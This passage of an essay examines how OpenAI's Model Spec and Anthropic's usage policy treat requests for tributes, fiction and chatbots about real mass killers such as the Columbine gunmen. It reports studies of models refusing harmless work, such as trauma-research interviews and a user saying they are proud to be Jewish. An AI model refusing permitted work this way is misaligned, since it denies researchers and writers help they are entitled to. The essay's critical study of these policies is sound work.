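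- A user is thinking of joining because the group supposedly defends traditions. The model mentions its violence and the legal risks, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts. A neutral account of how recruits usually join would break the rule.
- A user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model gives one short quotation, labels it as propaganda and explains the harm. Quoting it without criticism would break the rule.

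These examples support giving the student (A) a factual account of Columbine. They also mean that a user couldn't get a tribute to Islamic State by adding the kind of disclaimer many fans put in their profiles. The first and third examples show that a model should answer similar questions differently when a user seems drawn to the group.

However, three of the examples are about Islamic State and the fourth is about an antisemitic leaflet. None involves a lone attacker, a poem or a story. The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many examples in a later version of the document have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. These examples have the same problem, since a model needs little guidance to refuse a request for an Islamic State recruitment pamphlet.

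OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since October 2025, most recently on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises OpenAI's changelog for the latest revision and mentions no change to the rule on extremism. The rule is probably still in the Model Spec, though its wording may have changed.

### A killer who had no agenda

The Christchurch attacker killed for a political cause, so a model could reasonably treat a poem that calls him a saint as praise for that cause. A poem about his childhood is harder to fit under OpenAI's rule, which refers to agendas and not to the people who hold them. The rule is even harder to apply to a birthday poem (D) for the Columbine gunmen, because they had no political programme for it to endorse.

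Mass murder for its own sake is arguably an extremist agenda. The FBI's category of "nihilistic violent extremists" lends this some support, although Smith and his co-authors think the FBI defines the category too broadly. OpenAI's rule doesn't define an extremist agenda, so whether it covers the fandom's favourite killers may depend on a question that researchers dispute.

Some of OpenAI's other rules apply even when no ideology is involved. Its models must not encourage or promote illicit behaviour, which would rule out a poem urging readers to repeat the Columbine massacre. But wishing a dead gunman a happy birthday doesn't obviously encourage illicit behaviour. OpenAI also bans hateful content about people's race, religion and similar characteristics. That would cover a tribute to the Christchurch attacker that demeans Muslims, but not an affectionate poem about a school shooter. The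 rule on gore wouldn't apply either, because the poem contains none.

When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out the request, OpenAI says the model should assume good intentions and comply, which favours writing the poem. Meta, by contrast, removes unclear posts about a designated attacker.

OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In its example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, without questioning their plans, but refuse someone who says they want to build the bomb. Under this rule, the model can't decide whether to write the birthday poem by asking the user what it is for.

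The restriction makes sense because a user with bad intentions can lie, so asking for reasons mainly inconveniences honest people. But a model can use the reasons that honest people sometimes volunteer. OpenAI explains that helping someone who has stated an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. By analogy, if a user wants a poem because the gunmen "were right," writing it would endorse that view. The analogy is imperfect because admiring a killer, unlike building a bomb, is usually legal.

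### Whether the rule allows fiction

OpenAI's rule on gore makes an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts. Its exception for discussing extremism lists news, history and education, but not art. A strict reader would conclude that OpenAI left out art deliberately, so the exception might not cover a novelist who wanted a chapter narrated by one of the September 11 hijackers.

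Limiting OpenAI's exception to the three contexts it lists is probably too strict, because the phrase "in contexts like" introduces them as examples. A novel may not need the exception anyway, because a narrator or character can praise an attack without the novel endorsing it. In Don DeLillo's *Falling Man*, for example, a hijacker endorses the September 11 attacks, but the novel doesn't.

The answer depends on what a model treats as the "content". If it considers the stance of the whole work, DeLillo's chapters comply with the rule. If it considers each passage separately, a passage with a convincing narrator breaks the rule unless the exception covers it. It may not qualify, because a first-person account by a believer is not "from an objective point of view". A model asked for one chapter sees only that chapter, so it could easily judge the passages separately.

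OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* supports the more permissive reading, affirming that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model is causing significant harm. But this statement is about how models should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions, and discussing an idea is different from voicing it through a character.

The pamphlet example suggests where a fictional purpose might no longer justify a request. Suppose a novelist asks for the complete pamphlet that her character hands out at a school gate. Anyone could copy it out of the novel and use it. If a disclaimer doesn't make the pamphlet acceptable, putting it in a novel presumably doesn't either. The model could instead write the scene, quote a line or two of the pamphlet and show how a teenager reacts.

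All this may be irrelevant to the Columbine novelist (B), because the rule may not cover the gunmen. That gap protects her chapter, though it also makes the birthday poem hard to refuse. OpenAI could close the gap by extending the rule to praise of any mass killer, but without an exception for fiction, the new rule would leave her worse off than the current one.

### Text that the user supplies

Under a separate rule, OpenAI's models may translate, summarise or correct text that a user provides, even if they would normally refuse to write it, but they must not add new disallowed material. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds very little risk.

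This reasoning works well for correcting spelling or punctuation, because a model that fixes the commas in a fan's own poem improves it only slightly. It works much less well for translating a manifesto, because the translation's readers didn't already have a version they could understand.

The exception covers only "limited requests" and only content that OpenAI classes as restricted or sensitive. OpenAI's other prohibitions still apply, so a model would have to decide whether the rule on extremism is one of them, and whether translating a manifesto would "aid" the attacker's agenda. I think a fluent translation of the whole document clearly would. A moderator who needs a paragraph translated has a much better claim to the exception, and OpenAI lists content moderation among the legitimate uses.

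### Users who may be in danger

When a user seems vulnerable to radicalisation, OpenAI wants its models to calm the situation and discourage involvement in extremism without lecturing. Where relevant, they should explain that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited. This is good guidance for talking to a 15-year-old who has started quoting the Christchurch manifesto, but it is less useful for a girl who loves a Columbine gunman, because she may not hold an extremist ideology or belong to an extremist group.

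OpenAI's rule on self-harm may fit the girl's case better, given Herberhold's concern about self-harm among fans. OpenAI's models should respond supportively whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if they haven't mentioned suicide. If the girl hints, while asking for a poem, that she wants to be with the dead gunman, responding to that hint matters more than writing the poem.

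The Model Spec also has an example in which a user says he wants to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help doing it. OpenAI prefers that the model offer support and suggest talking to somebody rather than flatly refuse, and it treats asking whether he has a gun as a violation. A chatbot playing a Columbine gunman (E) would have to drop the character to reply the way OpenAI prefers.

In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on appropriate relational interactions with teenagers (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Because the fandom is so young, this could matter more than the rule on extremism for the boyfriend story (C) and the chatbot. The same update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks for a story about two outcasts taking revenge on their bullies is relying on such a premise, although a novelist may use one on purpose.

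### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 was much stricter about fiction than its current one, which took effect on 12 November 2026.

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists | Users must not "depict support" for them | Users must not provide "material support" for them |
| Real violence | No violent or gory content inspired by it | No equivalent ban |
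| Graphic violence | No promoting, trivialising or depicting it | No promoting, trivialising or glorifying it |
| Impersonation | No misleading impersonation without consent or legal right | No misleading impersonation, but users may create clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a version in between, which took effect on 15 September 2025. Some of these changes may date from then.

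Read literally, the 2024 policy banned much serious work. A screenwriter who asked Claude for help with *22 July* or *Utøya*, both violent films inspired by real violence, would have broken the rules, as would the Columbine novelist if her narrator pictured the shooting. Anthropic has since replaced "depicting" with "glorifying", so its ban on graphic violence no longer covers depiction alone.

The change to the clause on extremists is harder to assess. The old phrase, "depict support", could have covered a novel in which a character admires a terrorist, but it also covered an admirer's own poem to the Christchurch attacker. The new phrase, "material support", sounds narrower. Anthropic doesn't define it, but in American law it usually means practical help such as money, weapons or training, which a poem doesn't provide. The change gives novelists more freedom, though it may have removed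 Anthropic's clearest rule against tributes to extremists.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models but said users could still explore dark creative themes, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026). This shows that Anthropic doesn't regard dark fiction as abuse of Claude, but it doesn't establish how Claude should treat fiction about real killers.

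### Tributes under the current policy

Anthropic still bans promoting violent extremism and terrorism. It separately bans promoting "any act of violence or intimidation" that targets people. That rule doesn't mention ideology, so it covers killers who had no cause much better than OpenAI's rule on agendas does. A poem that says the Columbine victims got what they deserved would probably break it. The policy doesn't define "promote", but the more natural reading is that praising a past massacre can promote others like it, though one could argue that nobody can promote an attack that ended in 1999.

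The birthday poem is still unclear, because it may not mention the attack at all. Three other clauses come close.

The ban on celebrating "the suffering of individuals" would cover a script for the video in which fireworks display the number of people murdered in Christchurch. But the birthday poem celebrates the man who caused the suffering, and a user could say she feels only pity for his victims.

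The ban on glorifying graphic violence has the same weakness, because it is hard to apply to a poem that glorifies a violent man but depicts no violence.

"Trivialise" is probably the most useful word in the policy for the dancing clip (F), because showing a killer doing a popular dance at the school he attacked makes the massacre look like a joke. The word also fits the videos that show the Uvalde attacker among smiling children. But the policy's wording leaves unclear whether the clause covers these clips. It does if "graphic violence" includes the real massacre, but not if it means only violence that the viewer can see.

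Anthropic's policy protects victims somewhat more than OpenAI's Model Spec does. A story that names a murdered student and portrays his death as fair punishment for bullying would seem to violate Anthropic's policy by humiliating him and celebrating his suffering, provided that "individuals" in the policy includes the dead. The nearest rule in OpenAI's document is that models shouldn't abuse individuals gratuitously, but users can override it by explicitly asking for abuse. OpenAI's example is a professor who asks the model to roast him, which is a form of consent that a murdered student can't give.

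A clearer limit applies to the boyfriend story. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, and it bans sexualising anyone under 18, even in fiction or role-play. The Madison attacker was 15 and the Nashville attacker was 17, so a sexual story about either would break the policy however it portrayed the attack. Much of what these fans want is tenderness, though, and a romance with no sexual content wouldn't break these rules.

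Anthropic also forbids using its products to get around other platforms' rules. A user who says TikTok removed her tribute and asks Claude for a version that will stay up would break this rule, even if the tribute broke none of Anthropic's other rules.

### Chatbots and disclosed fiction

Anthropic prohibits users from impersonating real people to mislead an audience about who wrote something, or to convince anyone that they are talking to a human. The policy expressly allows clearly disclosed fiction, and any chatbot offered to consumers must tell them that it is an AI.

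A clearly labeled Columbine chatbot would satisfy both requirements, but the label wouldn't address the main objection, which is that the chatbot flatters a murderer. The impersonation rule is just as weak against bots of murdered children, because a stranger could comply by labeling one as fiction, even if the child's parents objected. The 2024 wording did mention consent, but only for impersonation that misled people.

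OpenAI's extremism rule, oddly, places the fewest limits on the killers who are most popular in the fandom. The rule has root authority, so a model playing the Christchurch attacker must not praise his agenda, which leaves a chatbot of him with little to say in character. A model playing a Columbine gunman faces no such limit until the character encourages someone to hurt people.

A business that builds such a chatbot on Claude takes on some of the risk. The law firm Marks & Clerk's note *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic regulates how people use Claude, so a company may be exposed by its customers' conduct. The firm advises companies to check whether their terms of use cover this. A platform would also have to enforce those terms, which Character.AI often failed to do.

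### Requests that no rule clearly covers

The birthday poem is such a request for both companies. According to thezvi, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. A model trained mainly on rules might write the poem because no rule forbids it, while one trained to have a good character might decline because a considerate person wouldn't write a love poem to a child's murderer. Training for character copes better with cases the rules don't cover, but users can't look up in advance how the model will respond. Considerate people could also disagree about whether to write the poem, particularly if the person asking were a lonely 14-year-old.

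OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec also gives values more prominence, organising the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI hopes this will help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

These values don't settle whether the model should write the poem either. The first and fourth favour giving the user what she asked for. Minimising harm favours refusing, more or less strongly depending on the weight the model gives to bereaved families and to the uncertain evidence about later attacks. OpenAI would have to rank these considerations, or add a worked example about a killer's admirer, to make the answer predictable from the document.

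The revision also includes a new section on using context and memory in proportion and with respect for privacy. Memory could help with requests for tributes, because a user's earlier requests for poems to four other killers are evidence of what a fifth is for. It can also mislead, because a student who has spent three weeks on a Columbine project will have asked about the gunmen far more often than most fans do.

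### Whether models follow the rules

Even a perfectly worded rule would not guarantee a particular reply from a model. *SpecEval* found significant gaps between what developers promise in their specifications and what their models do, though it did not test tributes to attackers.

The ADL's 2025 test of video generators partly shows how OpenAI handled tributes in practice. The Sandy Hook scene that Sora 2 refused to make promotes no political agenda, so OpenAI was apparently blocking more than its extremism rule clearly requires. Sora 2 did make the shirt with the heart, which shows a kind of affection that the written rules don't cover either. A video tool may have its own filters, so these results can't show how ChatGPT would respond to a request for a birthday poem.

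Anthropic can also act against users after they break its rules. A ban can stop someone from making more tributes to killers, but it cannot prevent the first. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many users had asked for praise of killers.

Automatic safeguards can act sooner, but they also stop some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says in its usage policy that being blocked doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. For example, a novelist may have followed every rule and still have a chapter about Columbine blocked halfway through.

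## How a model could decide a request

No published rule tells a model whether to write a birthday poem for a Columbine gunman, so the model has to judge the request itself. It could put the same questions to every request about a real attacker:

- Would the work present the killing as admirable, or the killer as someone to copy?
- If someone cut out a passage or a picture and posted it alone, would it serve as a tribute?
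- Does the work include the victims and what the attack did to people, or does it erase them?
- Does it contain details that would help an imitator?
- Does the conversation show admiration for the killer, a plan to attack, or distress?

Some of these questions matter more than others. A stated plan is enough reason to refuse, and so is a request for usable detail, however good the rest of the work is. Leaving out the victims is little evidence of glorification by itself, since *Nitram* leaves them out and is not a tribute. A model also can't refuse everything that admirers could cut into excerpts, because they have done that to serious films. But the risk matters more for a model than for a film director, because a model often produces only the excerpt.

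### The six Columbine requests

The model should give the student (A) a full answer. It can explain that the gunmen planned a bombing and that their bombs failed, without describing how they built the bombs or what went wrong. It should correct the story about the Trench Coat Mafia and mention that writers disagree about how isolated the gunmen were. People will disagree about smaller matters, such as whether to name the gunmen or quote their diaries. Quoting one or two sentences seems justified, because it lets the student compare what a gunman claimed with what he planned. The same answer would also be safe to give to someone who admires the gunmen.

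The novelist's chapter (B) is riskier if an admirer gets hold of it, because the gunman has to believe what he says. The model should still write it in his voice and without a lecture. It can tie his reasons to events in the scene, such as a quarrel at dinner or a message he ignores, so that no page reads like a speech someone could post. It should not portray a real classmate as a bully who deserves to die. Some people would insist on an invented gunman, because the chapter could hurt bereaved families however good it is. DeLillo similarly put an invented hijacker into the real attack of September 11. The model could suggest an invented gunman but shouldn't require one, since the novelist may have chosen Columbine to correct the myths about it.

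Thoughtful people are most likely to disagree about the boyfriend story (C). The model could write a sympathetic version in which the narrator has to live with what he did, and decline a version that leaves out or excuses the attack. If the user wants only tenderness, the model could write the romance about an invented boy instead. Neither version should contain anything sexual, because the characters are in high school. A bereaved parent might still fairly find any romance with the real attacker insulting, and a fan might fairly object that the model is imposing its taste in endings on a story that harms nobody.

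The model should decline the birthday poem (D), because nothing would be left of it without the affection for the killer. Someone who thinks a model should refuse only when it can point to a likely harm would write it, since the poem praises no violence and one more poem will hardly change the chance of an attack. But the families' feelings seem a sufficient reason to refuse in this case, because the user loses so little by a refusal. The model could instead offer a poem about being drawn to someone who did something terrible, which may be closer to what a lonely fan wanted to say.

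It should also decline to play the gunman in an open-ended conversation (E), because the user could later steer him towards romance or towards defending the murders. It can answer questions about him in its own voice, using what the records support. It could also write a short, complete interview in which the interviewer challenges him. Some teachers would find this too cautious, since students may remember a killer's excuses better after arguing with him. Students could argue with an invented offender instead.

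The model should decline to make the dancing clip (F), because the clip leaves almost no room for context and even a mocking caption is lost once someone downloads it. The model could instead help write a sketch that makes fun of the shooter's admirers, because a sketch contains its own point of view. Declining the clip does restrict satirists, who have good reasons to make murderous men look ridiculous. It is also hard to explain in principle why a model may show a dictator dancing but not a school shooter, though in practice the school shooter's fans already make this kind of clip to praise him.

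### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the user who wants the boyfriend story says she is 14. OpenAI has extra safeguards for users under 18, and it becomes better for the model to offer a story about an invented boy. The model also has more reason to ask how she is. But if the student asking about Columbine is 14, the model's account should change very little. Many pupils that age practise hiding from a gunman at school, and they may reasonably want to know why.

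Mourners, teachers and reporters mark the anniversary of the Columbine shooting on 20 April, as do the shooters' admirers, so the date of a request is by itself almost no evidence of its purpose. If someone asks for "a Columbine poem for today" and names nobody, the model can write about the people who died.

Changing the perpetrator's name may make no difference. A user who has failed to get the birthday poem might ask for one to a boy with an invented name but the gunman's birthday, school and coat, and fans would recognise him at once. If the user also invents the school, the date and the crime, the poem becomes ordinary fiction, and the model only has to check whether it makes a massacre look admirable.

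How the model should respond to a request to remove the victims depends on the reason for it. The novelist may want to spare the families, and a chapter set on the night before the attack hardly needs the victims. If the user with the boyfriend story wants them removed because they spoil the mood, she is asking for the version the model has already declined.

A request for more accuracy can also change the answer. The student might ask for an itemized list of what the gunmen wore and carried. A costume designer could need that list, but the student doesn't need it for an essay, and an imitator would find it useful. The model can leave out the list and still say that later attackers copied the clothes.

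### Between writing and refusing

OpenAI's models must not ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but OpenAI expects them to ask clarifying questions when they might otherwise misunderstand what the user wants. A model could therefore ask the novelist how much her readers already know about the attack, because any honest answer would help it write a better chapter. It would be worse to ask whether she is a fan of the attacker, since a fan could lie.

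*Beyond Compliance* (2026) gives some idea of how writers react to such questions. In the study, 22 creative writers commented on refusals of innocent requests, and some of the refusals began with a question. The writers' preferences depended on the stage of writing, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play, which suggests that no single approach will suit all writers. The researchers were studying refusals that might make writers think about their reliance on AI, so the study doesn't show how a novelist would react to a refusal on safety grounds.

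When a model writes a scene without the idealisation, it should tell the user. Otherwise, a user who asked for a tender romance and received a story about dread may think the model misunderstood her. One sentence is enough to let her object or choose the invented boy.

The wording of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no explanation, and 72% of them were identical. The usual reply was a short apology and a statement that it couldn't help. A bereaved sister and an admirer of the attacker could both get that reply without learning what the model would be willing to write. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons.

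Reasons for refusing can easily turn into a lecture, which a fan who writes that she does not condone the killings has probably heard before. The version of OpenAI's specification that *SpecEval* tested asked for refusals of about one sentence, with no preaching. Claude models scored badly on this because many of their refusals were long and could sound judgmental. For the birthday poem, a model could say it would rather not write a tribute to someone who murdered people, then make its other offer.

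### Talking to someone who identifies with an attacker

Herberhold's stoplight model can help a chatbot respond to the fan as well as the request. It distinguishes between people who love a killer, people who approve of the killings, and people who feel ready to attack. Herberhold designed it to complement existing threat assessment methods, which specialists use to judge whether someone is moving towards violence. She warns that neither finding a killer attractive nor identifying with the True Crime Community indicates an intention to attack, and says assessors should look for a cluster of warning signs.

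Herberhold finds such a cluster in the history of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had posted pictures of herself with guns and written on Reddit about setting a fire in her home. The attacker had dropped out of school, described herself as lonely and told ChatGPT about scenarios involving gun violence. She had also played a Roblox game set in a shopping mall that let her act as a shooter. Herberhold says that playing the game would not by itself indicate a risk.

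A model could apply the same reasoning. If a user calls a gunman cute and asks for a poem, it can decline kindly and continue the conversation. If she writes that he is the only person who would have understood her, it should set the poem aside and ask what has been happening in her life, including whether she has thought about hurting herself. If she adds that she has access to a gun and has chosen a date, the model should stop any fiction, try to calm the situation and urge her to contact someone who can help immediately. It should not supply details about past attacks.

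Herberhold offers no figures for how often the stoplight model sorts people correctly, and she classified the Tumbler Ridge attacker after the murders, when it was clear which signs mattered. She also had archived accounts and court documents, while a chatbot may have only three messages. The model's main use for a chatbot is probably to keep the chatbot from treating every admirer as a future killer.

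### What mistakes cost

A filter that blocks tributes will also block other requests. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests that name a real attacker, and 2% of them, or 20,000, seek a tribute. If the filter classifies 95% of each kind of request correctly, it blocks 19,000 requests for tributes and misses 1,000. It also blocks 5% of the other 980,000, or 49,000 requests from students, novelists, reporters and curious people, so only about 28% of the requests it blocks are for tributes.

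With these numbers, the filter catches 19,000 tributes and wrongly blocks 49,000 legitimate requests, so it does more good than harm only if a tribute is more than about 2.6 times as bad as turning away a legitimate user. Someone who believes that tributes get people killed would easily accept that ratio, but someone who thinks most of them go unread on teenagers' phones would not. The result also depends heavily on how rare tributes are. If they made up 0.2% of requests, the same filter would catch 1,900 and wrongly block 49,900, so a tribute would have to be more than about 26 times as bad.

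The calculation assumes that the filter can only block. If the filter passed doubtful requests to a model that could change the work, most of the 49,000 users would get something close to what they wanted. This is a strong practical argument for responses between writing and refusing, because they make mistakes less harmful even if nobody can make them less common.

The closest evidence comes from research on victims. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, gave two small Llama models interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence and asked them to identify the themes in each passage. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, although most prompts identified the work as research. Violent descriptions were the most common reason they gave. Some replies said the model could not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence".

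The men were describing violence that other people had committed against them. Refusals meant to prevent the glorification of violence removed up to 65% of what some of them had said. Larger commercial models would probably do better, but a group that analyses sensitive interviews on its own computers may not be able to run them.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested whether models that refuse more harmless requests are safer. Across 21 models that anyone can download, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how safe it was (correlation −0.032). The table gives results for five of the models on a benchmark of requests that sound risky but are mostly harmless.

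| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The Airavata model refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen did well on both measures, so a company can make a model safe without many wrongful refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas think models that refuse too much react to risky-sounding words instead of the purpose of a request. One Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Such a model could also refuse a historian's request about the 2018 synagogue attack in Pittsburgh because it mentions the victims' religion or the killer's name.

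Companies report much lower figures for their latest models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of that later model's documentation, quotes a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, which also responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests. In July 2026 Anthropic said Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. At 0.23%, the invented filter would wrongly block about 2,250 requests instead of 49,000. But Anthropic chose the test requests, and its results don't show how many, if any, concerned real killers.

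Independent testers still run into odd refusals. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) compares AI tools for designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four of its harmless prompts as supposed cyber threats, and refused them again when the testers retried. OpenAI's image generator refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. A novelist who writes about Columbine is likely to meet more refusals, because her subject does overlap with what the safeguards target.

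### How closely models follow their specifications

A company could settle how its models should handle the birthday poem by adding a rule or an example to its specification, but the models might not follow the addition. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models comply with the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with 72% of their test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own, using short guidelines that people had checked.

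Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the document, fewer than three per part on average, so the rule on extremism was probably tested with only a handful. The prompts were also simple and everyday, which makes them an easier test than requests from a fan who keeps rewording them until one works.

*SpecEval* proposed, as a minimum standard, that a company's model should follow the company's specification when the same model marks the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. All of them date from 2025 or earlier. Some low marks came from badly worded rules. OpenAI had told its models to offer only general advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Similarly, a model could write the birthday poem without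 breaking the letter of a rule about "extremist agendas".

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests on which good principles conflict and gave them to twelve models. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The novelist who wants a killer's chapter without a lecture raises the same problem with a much worse crime.

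In a random sample of these requests, all five OpenAI models tested complied with the Model Spec 76% of the time. Where the models disagreed sharply, all five complied only 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues often found that the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with the safety rules, so a model would break one or the other whatever it did. A request for a tribute can easily create this conflict, since the user may be a quiz-writer or a fan.

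Even the models that judged compliance often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One user asked a model to retell her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis so that her friends could relate to it. The model refused on grounds of respect for the history. One judge model rated the refusal appropriate, and another judged that the user was entitled to adapt her own family's story. People would disagree in much the same way over a comic poem about Columbine by a survivor's daughter.

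Companies could make these gaps easier to see. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers publish test results for each behaviour in their specifications and keep reporting after they release a model. A novelist or a bereaved family would learn far more from a separate figure for praise of killers than from an overall score of 87%.

### What a model can't see

A model that receives one request doesn't know the user's real age, what they asked for last week from another account, or where the result will go, but the company can look at more of this. OpenAI says that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within or across conversations. Its software flags accounts, and trained staff then read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper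 investigation. OpenAI informs the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. In rare cases of acute distress, it may also notify a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

Such a review could distinguish a fan who requests poems to many killers from a student with a long project on one attack. Neither pattern suggests the user is planning violence, so staff would need to look for the warning signs Herberhold describes.

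The Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it is to act on what a review finds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI flagged and banned the attacker's account about eight months before the murders but did not tell the police. The company said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral. DW reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

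OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. One of its vice-presidents said it would have reported the account under the new rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. That is easier to say with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many harmless users OpenAI would report to the police under the same rules. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI also promised to direct users in distress to local help and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

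Legal pressure may push companies further in this direction, because a company that fears being sued for failing to report a user has a reason to report many more users. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that people had already filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms before several new complaints about Tumbler Ridge in September 2026.

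Wider review can also harm people. A novelist may not want a stranger to read her drafts, and a 14-year-old who loves a dead gunman may stop confiding in anyone if a policeman comes to her door because of a poem. Bans can also backfire. Herberhold recommends that platforms consider freezing a worrying account and contacting the police before deleting it, because it may contain evidence. A ban also ends the conversation, which may be the only place some isolated users have said what they are thinking.
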